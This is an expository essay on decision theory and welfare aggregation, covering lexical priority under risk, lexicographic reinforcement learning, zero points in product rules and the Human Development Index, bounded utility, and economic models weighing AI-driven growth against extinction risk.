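*Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach 2018) defends lexical priority with two changes to decision theory, which *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith 2025) develops further. The first replaces an infinite penalty with a pair of numbers. Suppose a doctor must choose between three drugs with a 20%, a 1% and a one-in-100-million chance of killing the patient. If death has a utility of minus infinity, all three drugs have an expected utility of minus infinity, so none ranks above another. If death instead has a utility of (−1, 0) and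 a headache has a utility of (0, −1), the drugs have expected utilities of (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.00000001, 0), so the third is best.

This doesn't yet allow the drive to the pharmacy, because any negative first number is worse than any amount of headaches. Lee-Stronach's second change is to ignore outcomes whose probability is too low to matter. If the cutoff is one in 5 million and the drive has a one-in-100-million chance of killing someone, the planner can ignore that risk and make the trip.

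Smith objects that which outcomes fall below the cutoff depends on how the planner divides them up. Suppose a pile of 10 million identical-looking pills contains ten poisoned ones and the rest are painkillers. The chance of handing a friend a poisoned pill is one in a million, which is above the cutoff. But if each pill counts as a separate outcome, each poisoned pill has a chance of one in 10 million, and the planner can ignore all ten. The same is true of every painkiller, so no outcomes are left to evaluate. Lee-Stronach suggests ignoring only outcomes that are unlikely relative to the most likely one. This always leaves something to evaluate, but Smith shows that dividing the outcomes more finely can still change the answer.

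Smith proposes ignoring abnormal outcomes, meaning those that would need a special explanation, and using probabilities for the rest. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver would need such an explanation, perhaps a brake failure, but picking a poisoned pill at random would not, because every pill was equally available. Under Smith's rules, the outcome that at least one of several things happens is exactly as abnormal as the least abnormal of them, so nobody can justify ignoring a risk by dividing it into smaller parts.

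The same rules solve the problem of acts that are permissible individually but not together. If a fatal crash is abnormal enough to ignore on each of a billion trips, so is the outcome in which at least one trip ends in a fatal crash. But at one death per 100 million trips, a transport planner should expect about ten deaths over those billion trips, and could still ignore them. Yet one poisoned pill in a billion would be enough to forbid handing out a pill at random, however many headaches that would cure. Smith allows planners to ignore abnormal risks but doesn't require it, and doesn't argue that anything actually has lexical priority.

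A different approach keeps a single number but limits the total badness of headaches. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) discuss the general problem in *Axiological absolutism and risk*. In Smith's example of this approach, one headache scores −1, two score −1.5, three score −1.75 and so on, so no number of them is as bad as a death at −2. A one-in-100-million chance of a death scores only −0.00000002, so the drive to the pharmacy is clearly worthwhile. The drawback is that the second person's headache counts only half as much as the first person's, although it hurts just as much.

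### Lexicographic reinforcement learning

Lexicographic reinforcement learning trains a program to follow this kind of order. It puts one kind of value ahead of another, whereas leximin puts worse-off people first. For example, a delivery program's first objective might be to avoid injuries, and its second to deliver parcels.

The program receives a separate reward for each objective. For each action a in a situation s, it learns two estimates, Q₁(s, a) and Q₂(s, a), of how much reward of each kind will follow. It keeps only the actions with the highest Q₁, then picks the one with the highest Q₂ among them.

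When comparisons are exact, the second objective matters only if two actions tie on the first, and estimation errors break almost every tie. Suppose two routes each have a 1% chance of causing an injury, and the program has tried each 10,000 times. Its estimates are typically off by about 0.1 percentage points, so it might put the risks at 0.93% and 1.08%. It would then take the first route even if the second delivered twice as many parcels. Reducing the error to a tenth would take a hundred times as many trials.

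Designers therefore set a tolerance, τ, and keep every action whose Q₁ is within τ of the best. In this example, a tolerance of 0.3 percentage points would nearly always keep both routes. But because the second objective takes priority over the first within the tolerance, the program would also accept a real increase in risk of 0.25 percentage points, or one extra injury in every 400 trips, to deliver a single extra parcel.

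Small risks can build up. If each decision is allowed to add a 0.1% chance of disaster, 500 decisions can carry a total risk of about 39%. This is Huemer's problem with cutoffs again, and a program that makes thousands of decisions a day would run into it quickly.

A tolerance can also make choices inconsistent. Suppose routes A, B and C have estimated injury risks of 1%, 1.2% and 1.4%, and the riskier routes deliver more parcels. With a tolerance of 0.3 percentage points, the program rules out C, which is 0.4 points riskier than A, and selects B. If A closes, the program selects C, which is only 0.2 points riskier than B. Closing a route that the program wouldn't have used therefore leads to a riskier choice, which violates the condition in Nash's bargaining theory that removing unchosen options should not change the choice.

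Another method sets one tolerance, τ, for a whole run. It first finds the best achievable result on the first objective, then maximises the second while keeping the expected total loss on the first within τ. This stops small losses from building up within a run, but someone still has to decide whether a run means one trip, a year of trips, or all the trips made by every copy of the program.

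## Where the zero point comes from, and what moving it does

The sum requires a common unit of utility, and the product requires each person's zero point. Supporters of the two rules disagree partly about which of these is easier to determine. Every rule in the power-mean family needs at least one of them.

The reason is easiest to see for a rule that adds up some function g of each person's utility, as every power mean except the minimum in effect does. Suppose an option would raise Ann's utility from 3 to 5 and lower Ben's from 10 to 9, and the rule counts her gain as exactly equal to his loss. If Ann's zero moves down by 20, her utility instead rises from 23 to 25. For the ranking to stay the same, g(25) − g(23) must equal g(5) − g(3). The same holds for every shift and every size of gain, so gains of the same size must count equally wherever they start. Only a straight line has this property,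 so the rule must rank outcomes as the sum of utilities does.

Halving Ann's unit instead makes her gain a rise from 6 to 10. This leaves the ranking unchanged only if equal ratios count equally, so g must be a logarithm and the rule must be the product. Since g can't be both a straight line and a logarithm, no rule passes both tests. Moulin notes in *Cardinal Welfarism* that the two results hold even among rules that let unaffected people influence the ranking.

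### Exaggerating units and zeros

Because the product ignores units, people can't change the outcome by exaggerating the scale of their utilities. In a small version of Moulin's example, four people share a room with one radio. Three like only jazz and one likes only news, and each person's utility is the share of the day their station is on. The product is highest when jazz plays three-quarters of the time. If the news fan claims to enjoy news a hundred times as much as the others enjoy jazz, maximizing the sum gives news the whole day, while maximizing the product still gives it a quarter.

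A different lie works against the product rule. Suppose the news fan claims that any share of news up to 20% of the day is worthless. This raises the fan's zero, and the product rule now gives news 40% of the day. Moulin points out that a person always gains by raising their own zero under the product rule, and under the worst-off rule too.

Honest people can also disagree about the zero. Moulin considers where to put a public facility on a street when everyone wants to live near it. Suppose the street is 1 km long, with one resident at the western end and another at the midpoint. Under one convention, a resident's utility is 1 km minus their distance from the facility, and maximising the product of utilities puts the facility halfway between the two homes, 250 metres from each. Another convention sets each resident's zero at the location on the street that is worst for them. The resident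 at the midpoint is never more than 500 metres from the facility, so this convention lowers their utility by 500 metres at every location, and maximising the product then puts the facility at their home. Under either convention, the sum of utilities is the same at every location between the two homes.

### Adding a constant

The usual repair for a product that collapses at zero is to add a small constant, ε, to every utility before multiplying. Between (0, 100) and (4, 4), the comparison is then between

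ε(100 + ε) and (4 + ε)²

The ε² terms cancel, and the unequal pair wins when 92ε is greater than 16, or ε is above about 0.174. Changing the added constant from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore switches the choice from the equal pair to the unequal pair, with no new information about the two people. If the better-off person had 1,000, the switch would come at about 0.016, so a constant that doesn't affect one choice may decide another.

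The repair also removes the product's special advantage, which is that its rankings don't depend on the units of utility. Dividing everybody's utilities by 10 turns the pairs into (0, 10) and (0.4, 0.4). With ε still at 0.1, the unequal pair now scores higher, 1.01 to 0.25, whereas in the original units it scored lower, 10.01 to 16.81.

The choice of ε determines where the product falls between two very different rules. When ε is very large, the product ranks options almost exactly as the sum does. When ε is small enough, the ranking matches the two-step repair for indivisible goods, which first minimizes the number of people at zero.

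Negative utilities are harder to handle, because ε would have to exceed the worst loss anyone could suffer. *Nash social welfare orderings* (2001) identifies the rules that remain if utilities can be negative and the choice of each person's unit still must not affect the ranking. Under fairly mild conditions, a product-type formula ranks outcomes that have the same people above and below zero. If the formula differs between two patterns of who is above and below zero, a fixed ranking of the patterns decides between them, regardless of the amounts. Changing Ann's unit can turn a utility of −1 into −0.001 or −1,000 but can't make it positive, so the rule can't weigh the size of her loss against someone else's gain.

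### An index with natural zeros

The Human Development Index is a public example of a zero set by convention. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published it since 1990 to summarize health, schooling and income in each country. The index combines these three dimensions rather than several people's utilities, but the arithmetic is the same. In 2010 UNDP replaced the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean, so that a gain in one dimension would no longer make up for an equal loss in another.

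The method in UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) first converts each dimension to a scale from 0 to 1, using a minimum that UNDP calls a "natural zero" and a maximum that serves as a target. Life expectancy runs from 20 to 85 years, and income per person from $100 to $75,000 on a logarithmic scale. The minimum for schooling is zero years.

In 2023 Benin had indices of 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. Their geometric mean is 0.515 and their arithmetic mean is 0.525, so the choice of formula hardly matters. If Benin's education index were zero, the geometric mean would be 0 and the arithmetic mean would be 0.393.

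No country is likely to score zero, partly because the education index is an arithmetic mean of the schooling that adults have had and the schooling that children can expect. If Benin's adults had no schooling but its children's prospects were unchanged, the country would still score 0.464. UNDP defends this average by arguing that many developing countries have poorly schooled adults but are eager to enrol their children.

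UNDP justifies each of the three zeros differently. It sets the zero for life expectancy at 20 years because no country in the 20th century had a lower figure, and the zero for income at $100 a head because economies close to that level produce a good deal that official figures miss. It sets the zero for education at no schooling because societies can subsist without formal education. That is true, but it is an odd reason to combine with a geometric mean, because a society without schools would score exactly 0 however long and comfortably its people lived.

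These zeros affect rankings, while the maximums mostly don't. Raising the maximum for life expectancy would multiply every country's health index by the same factor, which would leave a ranking by geometric mean unchanged. Raising the minimum from 20 to 25 years would lower Benin's overall score by about 0.009, while a country with a life expectancy of 83 would lose almost nothing. For comparison, the global index rose by just 0.001 in 2025, according to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026). A new minimum would widen the measured gap between rich and poor countries, but it wouldn't account for that slowdown, because it would apply to every year.

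### One extra year of school

UNDP also publishes a version of the index that marks countries down for inequality. It uses one of Atkinson's measures of inequality,

A = 1 − g/μ

where g is the geometric mean of people's schooling, income or length of life, and μ is the arithmetic mean. If everyone has the same amount, A is 0. If a single person has none, g is 0 and A is 1, the value for the greatest possible inequality. One unschooled adult would wipe out a whole country's education index, and with it the country's overall score.

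UNDP therefore adds one year to everyone's schooling before calculating A. Suppose nine people have ten years of school and one has none. A is about 0.13 with the extra year, but would be 0.31 if UNDP added one month and 0.51 if it added one day. This choice may matter a lot for Nepal's score. Nepal's value of A for schooling is 0.398, higher than for income or length of life, and inequality in all three lowers its score from 0.622 to 0.437.

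Atkinson's family of indices can avoid the added constant. Replacing the geometric mean with the power mean at p = 1/2 gives A = 0.10 for the same ten people, whether the unit is years, months or days. Someone still has to choose p, but that is a choice about how much inequality matters, which people can argue about directly.

### The price of a year of life

Martin Ravallion, an economist then at the World Bank, objected to the new index as soon as it appeared. His *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2010) argued that the index had sharply cut the weight on longevity in poor countries and valued extra schooling at many times its economic return.

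Zimbabwe had the lowest score in the 2010 report, 0.14, because its income was barely above the minimum. The Democratic Republic of the Congo was next, at 0.24. According to Ravallion's *How can Zimbabwe avoid having the world’s worst Human Development Index?*, Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to match Congo's score through health alone, or 41 years of schooling to match it through education alone. An income of $240 per person would also have been enough, and that was only about halfway to Congo's income.

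The same figures imply a price for a year of life: the extra income that would keep a country's score unchanged if its life expectancy fell by one year. *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) put it at $0.51 in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. If a poor country's health system collapsed, even slight economic growth could therefore raise its score.

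The role of the zero is easy to work out. For a small change, the geometric mean prices a year of life at

Y × ln(Y/Y₀) / (L − 20)

where Y is income per person, Y₀ is the minimum income and L is life expectancy. As Y approaches Y₀, the logarithm approaches zero, and the price of a year of life falls to nothing.

An imaginary country has an income of $110, a life expectancy of 46 and an education index of 0.5. The table shows its score and the price of a year of life with the minimum income set at $100 and at $50.

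| Formula | Score, $100 minimum | Score, $50 minimum | Year of life, $100 minimum | Year of life, $50 minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arithmetic mean | 0.305 | 0.336 | $11.20 | $12.38 |
| power mean, p = 1/2 | 0.237 | 0.309 | $2.13 | $6.43 |
| geometric mean | 0.142 | 0.278 | $0.40 | $3.34 |

Under the geometric mean, halving the minimum income nearly doubles the country's score and multiplies the price of a year of life by eight. Under the arithmetic mean, both rise by about a tenth. Ravallion also attributed most of the change in 2010 to the geometric mean, though he noted that different limits would have made the change smaller. He thought the minimum income was probably too high.

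### What the defenders said

Easterly and Freschi (2010), in *The First Law of Development Stats*, complained that the new formula made Africa look worse. Rodríguez (2010), in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, replied for the UNDP office that produces the index. He argued that the method should be judged on whether it made sense, not on how any one region came out. That is fair, but it leaves open whether a method under which a year of life is worth 51 cents makes sense.

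In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion reports that Rodríguez also called such prices irrelevant to the index and said they were low in poor countries because an extra dollar does more there. The second point explains some of the gap. With income on a logarithmic scale, the price of a year would be proportional to income even under an arithmetic mean, and the richest country's income was 460 times the poorest's. But the price was over 17,000 times higher, so a factor of about 37 remains. On the first point, Ravallion answered that UNDP had changed the formula because it disliked the old trade-offs, so it could hardly refuse to discuss the new ones. I find no good answer to this in the exchange.

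Klugman, Rodriguez and Choi (2011), in *The HDI 2010*, attribute the index's popularity to its simplicity and to its message that development is much more than economic growth. The Zimbabwean figures fit that message poorly, since growth was the only realistic way for the country to leave last place. Even Sudhir Anand, whose work with Amartya Sen UNDP cites for its logarithmic treatment of income, calls Ravallion's criticism compelling in *Recasting Human Development Measures* (2018).

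Ravallion agreed that the old index was wrong to treat the dimensions as perfect substitutes, and proposed an alternative devised by the economist Satya Chakravarty. A typical version averages the square roots of the three indices, which gives the same ranking as the power mean with p = 1/2. A zero in one index then lowers a country's score by only a limited amount. Zambrano (2017), in *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, found that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the official index but rank countries less sensibly. Zambrano proposes dropping the assumptions responsible for each fault and asking the public what the trade-offs should be.

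Checking the data for zeros would not have revealed a problem, because no country in this dispute was at zero. Zimbabwe was just above it, where the geometric mean gives a positive score that looks like any other. When an objective's zeros are set by convention, a better check is to move each zero within its plausible range and see whether the ranking changes. If it does, the ranking depends on the convention, and whoever chose the convention should have to defend it.

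### Zeros that the data cannot supply

The problem is worse when utilities are inferred from people's choices between pairs of options. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studies how to train a language model on such comparisons from several groups. The method learns a separate reward function for each group, then combines them by the sum, the product or the minimum. In the paper's standard model, the chance that a group prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 1 to all of a group's rewards therefore fits the comparisons equally well, so the zero point can't be determined from them, however many are collected.

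Their opening example has two groups of equal size and three options. The first group's rewards for A, B and C are 1, 1/2 and 0, and the second group's are 0, 1/2 and 1. All three options have the same sum, while the product selects the compromise, B. That selection depends on giving each group's least favourite option a reward of zero. If the first group's rewards were 2, 3/2 and 1, its comparisons would look the same, but the products would be 0 for A, 3/4 for B and 1 for C. The product would then select C, which is the second group's favourite and the first group's least favourite.

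## Whether unlimited losses and gains should decide a choice

Fixing the zero point leaves open how bad it is to fall close to it. Economists judge risks to a whole society with formulas that fall without limit near zero, like the logarithm behind the product rule. Under such formulas, a tiny chance of ruin can outweigh everything else. Enormous gains cause a similar problem if their value is unlimited. One can accept these results, put limits on utility, or ignore very small probabilities, but each option has drawbacks.

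### Losses without a floor

The usual formula for the utility of consuming an amount c is

u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ln c when γ = 1

Economists call this constant relative risk aversion. The parameter γ controls how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 2, someone who consumes twice as much gets a quarter of the benefit from an extra dollar. The formula then becomes u(c) = −1/c, the same curve as in the power mean with p = −1. Halving consumption from 1 to 0.5 lowers utility by 1, while halving it from 0.01 to 0.005 lowers utility by 100.

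Suppose a society consumes 1 today, and the chance that its future consumption falls below any level c between 0 and 1 is c^k. The probability density is then k·c^(k−1), and a lower k makes disasters more likely. For k above 1, expected utility is

∫₀¹ (−1/c) · k·c^(k−1) dc = −k/(k−1)

At k = 2, expected utility is −2, the same as for a certain fall to half of today's consumption. If k is 1 or less, expected utility is minus infinity, and a planner would accept any certain loss short of total ruin to avoid the gamble.

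The obvious remedy is to set a floor, m, and count any outcome below m as m. With k = 1/2, expected utility is then −(2/√m − 1). If the floor is 0.01, expected utility is −19, and the planner would give up about 95% of consumption to remove the risk. If the floor is 0.0001, expected utility is −199, and the planner would give up 99.5%. With k = 2, the same change in the floor only moves expected utility from −1.99 to −1.9999.

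When k = 1/2, there is a 10% chance of losing 99% of consumption. Expected utility without a floor is still minus infinity even if there is only a one-in-a-million chance of facing this gamble and consumption otherwise stays at 1. With a floor of one trillionth, the planner would give up two-thirds of consumption to remove the one-in-a-million risk.

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that ordinary scientific uncertainty leads to infinities of this kind. The argument, which Weitzman called the dismal theorem, goes as follows:

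1. Nobody knows how much people will consume in about two centuries. Let y be the size of a fall on a logarithmic scale, so that future consumption is e^(−y) of today's.
2. If y follows a bell curve with a known spread, large falls become unlikely so quickly that the expected benefit of one extra unit of future consumption is finite.
3. But people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. Allowing for the chance that it is larger than it looks gives the curve fatter tails. The probability of a fall of size y then shrinks only as a power of y, such as 1/y⁴ or 1/y¹⁰⁰. More observations raise the power.
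4. The benefit of an extra unit after such a fall is e^(γy). An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the expected benefit is infinite, however many observations there are.

How much this matters depends on the power. If γ is 2 and probabilities shrink as 1/y¹⁰⁰, larger losses start to add more to the total only once consumption is below about 10⁻²² of today's level, a level with no physical meaning. If probabilities shrink as 1/y⁴, this starts at about 14% of today's level, a loss people can imagine. The theorem is therefore most worrying where there is little evidence. Weitzman thought climate change was such a case, and guessed, very roughly, that there was a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10 °C and a 1% chance of more than 20 °C.

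Weitzman set a floor on consumption, so he didn't conclude that society should pay an infinite amount. He based the floor on the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay to reduce small risks of death. This value is roughly 100 times a person's yearly consumption. With γ = 2, it puts the floor, the level at which a person dies, at about 1% of today's consumption. The survival of civilisation is presumably worth more per person. If it is worth 1,000 times yearly consumption, the floor drops to 0.1%, and expected utility in the example with k = 1/2 falls from −19 to −62.

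This bound is better than an arbitrary one because it comes from choices people actually make. But those choices are about individual deaths, and Weitzman hoped for accuracy only to within a factor of about ten. Enough data would make the worst outcomes negligible for any fixed floor, but however much data there is, lowering the floor far enough makes them dominate again.

### Objections to the theorem

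In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) objected that the theorem contains no policy. If nothing we do can prevent the very worst outcomes, they are no reason to choose one policy over another. Nordhaus also looked for fat tails in the output of 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. The estimate of k was 4.22 for falls of more than 15% and 2.36 for falls of more than 70%. With either value, expected utility in the example above is finite.

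The second estimate gives only limited reassurance. Its standard error is 0.75, which Nordhaus says is too low because the periods in the data overlap. The most extreme observations all come from Liberia. Countries in crisis can also get aid and imports from others, which wouldn't be possible in a global collapse.

Other economists pointed out that the theorem is about the value of the first extra unit of future consumption, which can be infinite even if the best total sacrifice is modest. Suppose a society consuming 1 today faces the gamble with k = 1/2 tomorrow, and both periods count equally. If whatever it saves is certain to be available tomorrow, it should save about 40%, because future consumption then can't fall below the amount saved. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, replies that no climate policy can guarantee such a transfer.

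Millner also considers whether fat tails are realistic. The theorem depends on a particular way of representing ignorance about the spread, and another standard method gives thin tails. Physics may also limit how much the planet can warm by any given date. But even limited warming could reduce consumption to zero. Many climate models assume that people would still consume something if the average temperature reached the boiling point of blood. If there is any chance of zero consumption, expected utility is minus infinity whenever γ is 1 or more.

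Millner finds the objections to the utility function itself the most convincing. Nordhaus gives the example of an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. With γ above 1, the function implies that we should pay even if the chance of impact were 10 to the power of minus a million. Hardly anyone would agree to this, so the function describes people's preferences poorly.

A simple alternative is to add a constant to consumption, as in u(c) = −1/(c + 0.1), so that zero consumption is very bad but not infinitely bad. With k = 1/2, expected utility is then about −4. With a constant of 0.01 it is about −15, so choosing the constant still requires a judgement about how bad total ruin is. Asking people for that judgement may not settle the matter, because social welfare can fall without limit even if every individual's utility has a lower bound, as Millner shows. For example, if the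 worst possible utility is −2 for half the population, −4 for a quarter, −8 for an eighth and so on, each group lowers the average by 1. With an endless series of groups, the average has no lower bound, and ever smaller groups of very risk-averse people determine the result.

### Enormous gains at tiny odds

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes someone on their deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of 10 years, and then to swap that for one with about a 99.8% chance of 100 years. Each swap seems a good deal, because it multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by only a thousandth of its value. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of an unimaginably long life, and will almost certainly die that night.

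Any theory of how to rank such gambles has to be at least one of the following:

- **Reckless:** for any certain good, and any positive probability, however tiny, some large enough prize at that probability is better.
- **Timid:** sometimes no increase in a prize, however large, can make up for a very slight fall in its probability.
- **Non-transitive:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

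If a theory isn't timid, a large enough prize makes each swap attractive. If the theory is also transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first, which makes the theory reckless. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, so they concentrate on timidity and recklessness.

Maximising expected value is reckless if value has no upper limit. On the total view it has none, because doubling the number of good lives doubles their value. Ordinary caution about risk doesn't necessarily prevent this recklessness. Some theories give a small chance of winning less weight than its probability, but as long as the weight is above zero, a large enough prize makes up for it.

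*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) shows why the common defence of maximising expected value, that it gives the best results in the long run, doesn't justify long shots. In one example, Satan offers a vast number of happy planets if a biased coin lands on heads, and fifty years of agony for everyone on Earth if it lands on tails. He repeats the offer every fifty years for a billion years, but the chance of getting heads even once is negligible. Someone who maximises expected value accepts every time and almost certainly causes a billion years of agony.

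### Gambles with endless prizes

Unlimited value also leads to contradictions when a gamble has infinitely many possible prizes. Suppose a gamble's prize is worth 1 with probability 1/2, 3 with probability 1/4, 9 with probability 1/8, and so on. Now replace each prize with a coin toss between a prize worth three times as much and nothing. Each toss is worth 1.5 times the prize it replaces on average, so the new gamble should be better. But it offers the same chances of 3, 9 and every larger prize as the original, and a 1/2 chance of nothing instead of a 1/2 chance of 1, so it should also be worse.

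But the new gamble pays 3 with probability 1/4, 9 with probability 1/8, and so on, and nothing otherwise. It is the original gamble without the prize of 1, so it should be worse.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published a general version of this argument in 2022 that doesn't assume people maximise expected utility. It needs only an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last in the sense used here, and the principle that replacing every possible result of a gamble with something better improves the gamble. A defender of unlimited value can remove the contradiction by restricting that principle to gambles with finitely many outcomes, but the principle seems just as reasonable for infinite gambles.

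Beckstead and Thomas add that reckless theories rank any chance of an infinite prize, however small, above the certainty of any finite prize. They also argue that people with even slight confidence in a reckless theory will make reckless choices if they handle moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility.

### A ceiling on value

Putting an upper limit on utility avoids both the long shots and the contradiction. A simple example is

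f(W) = W/(W + 1,000)

where W is total wellbeing. This rises with W but never reaches 1. A total of 1 million scores about 0.999, and a total of 1 billion is only about 0.001 better. A planner would therefore refuse to swap a certain million for a 99.8% chance of a billion.

That is the first objection, since a thousandfold gain seems worth a 0.2% risk. Beckstead and Thomas strengthen it with a raffle that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose the raffle is changed so that a winning ticket saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 otherwise. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller by one. After 1,000 changes in total, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives. A timid theory can imply that this final raffle is no better than the original, even though every change looks like a clear improvement.

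A ceiling also makes choices depend on people they can't affect. With the formula above, a certain gain of 1,000 is better than an even chance of 5,000 if nobody else exists, scoring 0.5 against about 0.42. If a distant galaxy already contains 1 million units of wellbeing, both options add very little to the score, but the gamble adds about two and a half times as much as the certain gain, so learning about the galaxy reverses the choice. This is the same failure of separability as in the happy aliens case.

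The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell has shown that this argument is less decisive than it seems. The general principle that unaffected people shouldn't change a choice also conflicts with recklessness when gambles have infinitely many possible prizes. A version restricted to simpler gambles does support recklessness. The argument therefore counts against a ceiling only if we can explain why the principle should apply to those gambles and not others. Russell thinks every remaining consistent position is very strange.

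Kosonen identifies another problem. A planner who adds up wellbeing and then applies a bounded utility function can choose a prospect that is worse for some people and better for nobody. Suppose a coin toss gives Ann and Ben either 1,000 units of wellbeing each or nothing. An alternative gives Ann 990 on heads and Ben 990 on tails. Each person still has an even chance of winning, but the prize is smaller, so both should prefer the first option. One such function gives the first option an expected score of 0.33 and the second about 0.50, so the planner would choose the second.

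One could defend the planner's choice by saying that the first option might leave everybody with nothing, but this defence abandons Harsanyi's assumption that the planner should agree when everyone prefers the same option. Many people do think a 10% chance of human extinction is worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although each person's risk is the same.

A lower limit on utility is harder to accept. It would stop enormous losses from dominating a choice, but near the limit, the torture of millions more people would hardly matter. Beckstead and Thomas point out that extra years of bad life don't seem to become less bad as they add up. Some formulas, including exponential welfare functions, limit gains but not losses.

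### Ignoring small probabilities

Another way to avoid long shots is to treat very unlikely outcomes as impossible, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. This sets no limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. It also fits how people behave, since few would hand money to a stranger who promised a quadrillion happy days in return. But as in the earlier poisoned-pills case, the result can depend on how finely one divides the outcomes.

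Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version called tail discounting. With a cutoff of 1%, the planner sorts each option's possible outcomes from worst to best, sets aside the worst 1% and the best 1%, and compares the averages of what remains. The planner uses the extremes only to break ties. Dividing an outcome into nearly identical versions now makes almost no difference, because those versions stay next to each other in the order.

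This rule is still very timid. It ranks saving one life for certain above a 0.9% chance of saving a billion, and it gives no weight to a 0.9% chance of extinction unless the options are otherwise equal.

Discounting can also make a planner change its mind in a predictable way. With the same cutoff, a 2% chance of saving a million lives easily beats saving one life for certain, because the cutoff removes only half of that chance. Now suppose there is only a 10% chance that this choice will arise. Beforehand, the gamble has a 0.2% chance of success, which the planner ignores, so it plans to save the one life. If the choice does arise, it will choose the gamble instead.

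Such a planner might pay a small fee to commit to the modest plan and another to get out of it. Kosonen considers this kind of exploitation a difficult problem for discounting. The planner could avoid it by always sticking to its first plan, but it would then turn down a 2% chance of saving a million lives when the opportunity arrived.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney has proposed a less arbitrary way to separate ordinary risks from extreme long shots. It uses stochastic dominance, under which one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some levels. Our choices affect only a small part of the world, and we are very uncertain how good the rest is.

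Suppose this uncertainty is symmetrical, and the chance that the rest of the world is extremely bad falls by 10% with each unit of badness. A certain gain of 1 then reduces the chance of ending up below any very low level by 10%. A 50% chance of gaining 4 reduces that chance by about 17%, and is also more likely than the certain gain to reach every higher level, so dominance requires taking the gamble. A 5% chance of a prize can reduce the chance of ending up below a very low level by at most 5%, however large the prize, so dominance doesn't require choosing it over the certain gain.

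The more uncertain people are about the rest of the world, the lower a long shot's probability must be before refusing it is acceptable. This cutoff depends on evidence rather than a number somebody picked, which is an advantage over ordinary discounting. But dominance only permits people to refuse long shots, without requiring them to, so an objective that must yield a single choice would need a further rule.

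### Growth from AI against the risk of extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) applies these ideas to a choice between faster economic growth and human survival. In the simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. The growth rate is generous, and Jones says the risk figure is made up.

Death has a utility of zero. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times an average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. With today's consumption set to 1, this gives

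- u(c) = 6 + ln c for log utility (γ = 1)
- u(c) = 7 − 1/c for γ = 2

Log utility has no upper limit, while the second formula cannot exceed 7. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than 10 times yearly consumption, because 10% growth then outweighs a 1% chance of death. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to their consumption, so eventually it is best to stop using AI.

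With log utility, that point comes after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total extinction risk has reached 33%. With γ = 2, it comes after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk has reached 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, it is best not to use the AI at all under either formula, because a year of life is already worth more than five times yearly consumption.

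In a second model, the AI poses an extinction risk only once, when people first deploy it. The AI then either raises yearly growth from 2% to 10% or immediately makes consumption infinite. It may also halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
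|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this recklessness unappealing. With γ = 2, infinite consumption raises utility only from 6 to 7, which is worth an extinction risk of up to one in seven if consumption would otherwise stay where it is. Allowing for ordinary growth, which would eventually close much of the gap anyway, halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

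The bounded formula gives sensible answers about enormous wealth but bad ones about poverty. Utility falls below zero when consumption is under about $5,700 a year, one-seventh of today's US average. This implies that such a life is worse than death, although billions of people live on less. Under log utility, the threshold is only about $100 a year.

Longer lives change the results because the ceiling limits the utility of each year of life, not the number of years or people. Jones also tries a lower discount rate, which gives future welfare more weight. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because the model adds up welfare over everyone alive and fewer deaths mean a larger population for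 a very long time. Limiting each person's utility therefore doesn't prevent reckless choices if the total can still grow without limit.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from a 1% extinction risk over the next decade and assumes that spending could remove up to half of it. If a person's life is worth $10 million, a 1% risk of death is a loss of $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level averages 8.1%, but in a third of them it is zero, mostly because the risk is very low or money does little to reduce it.

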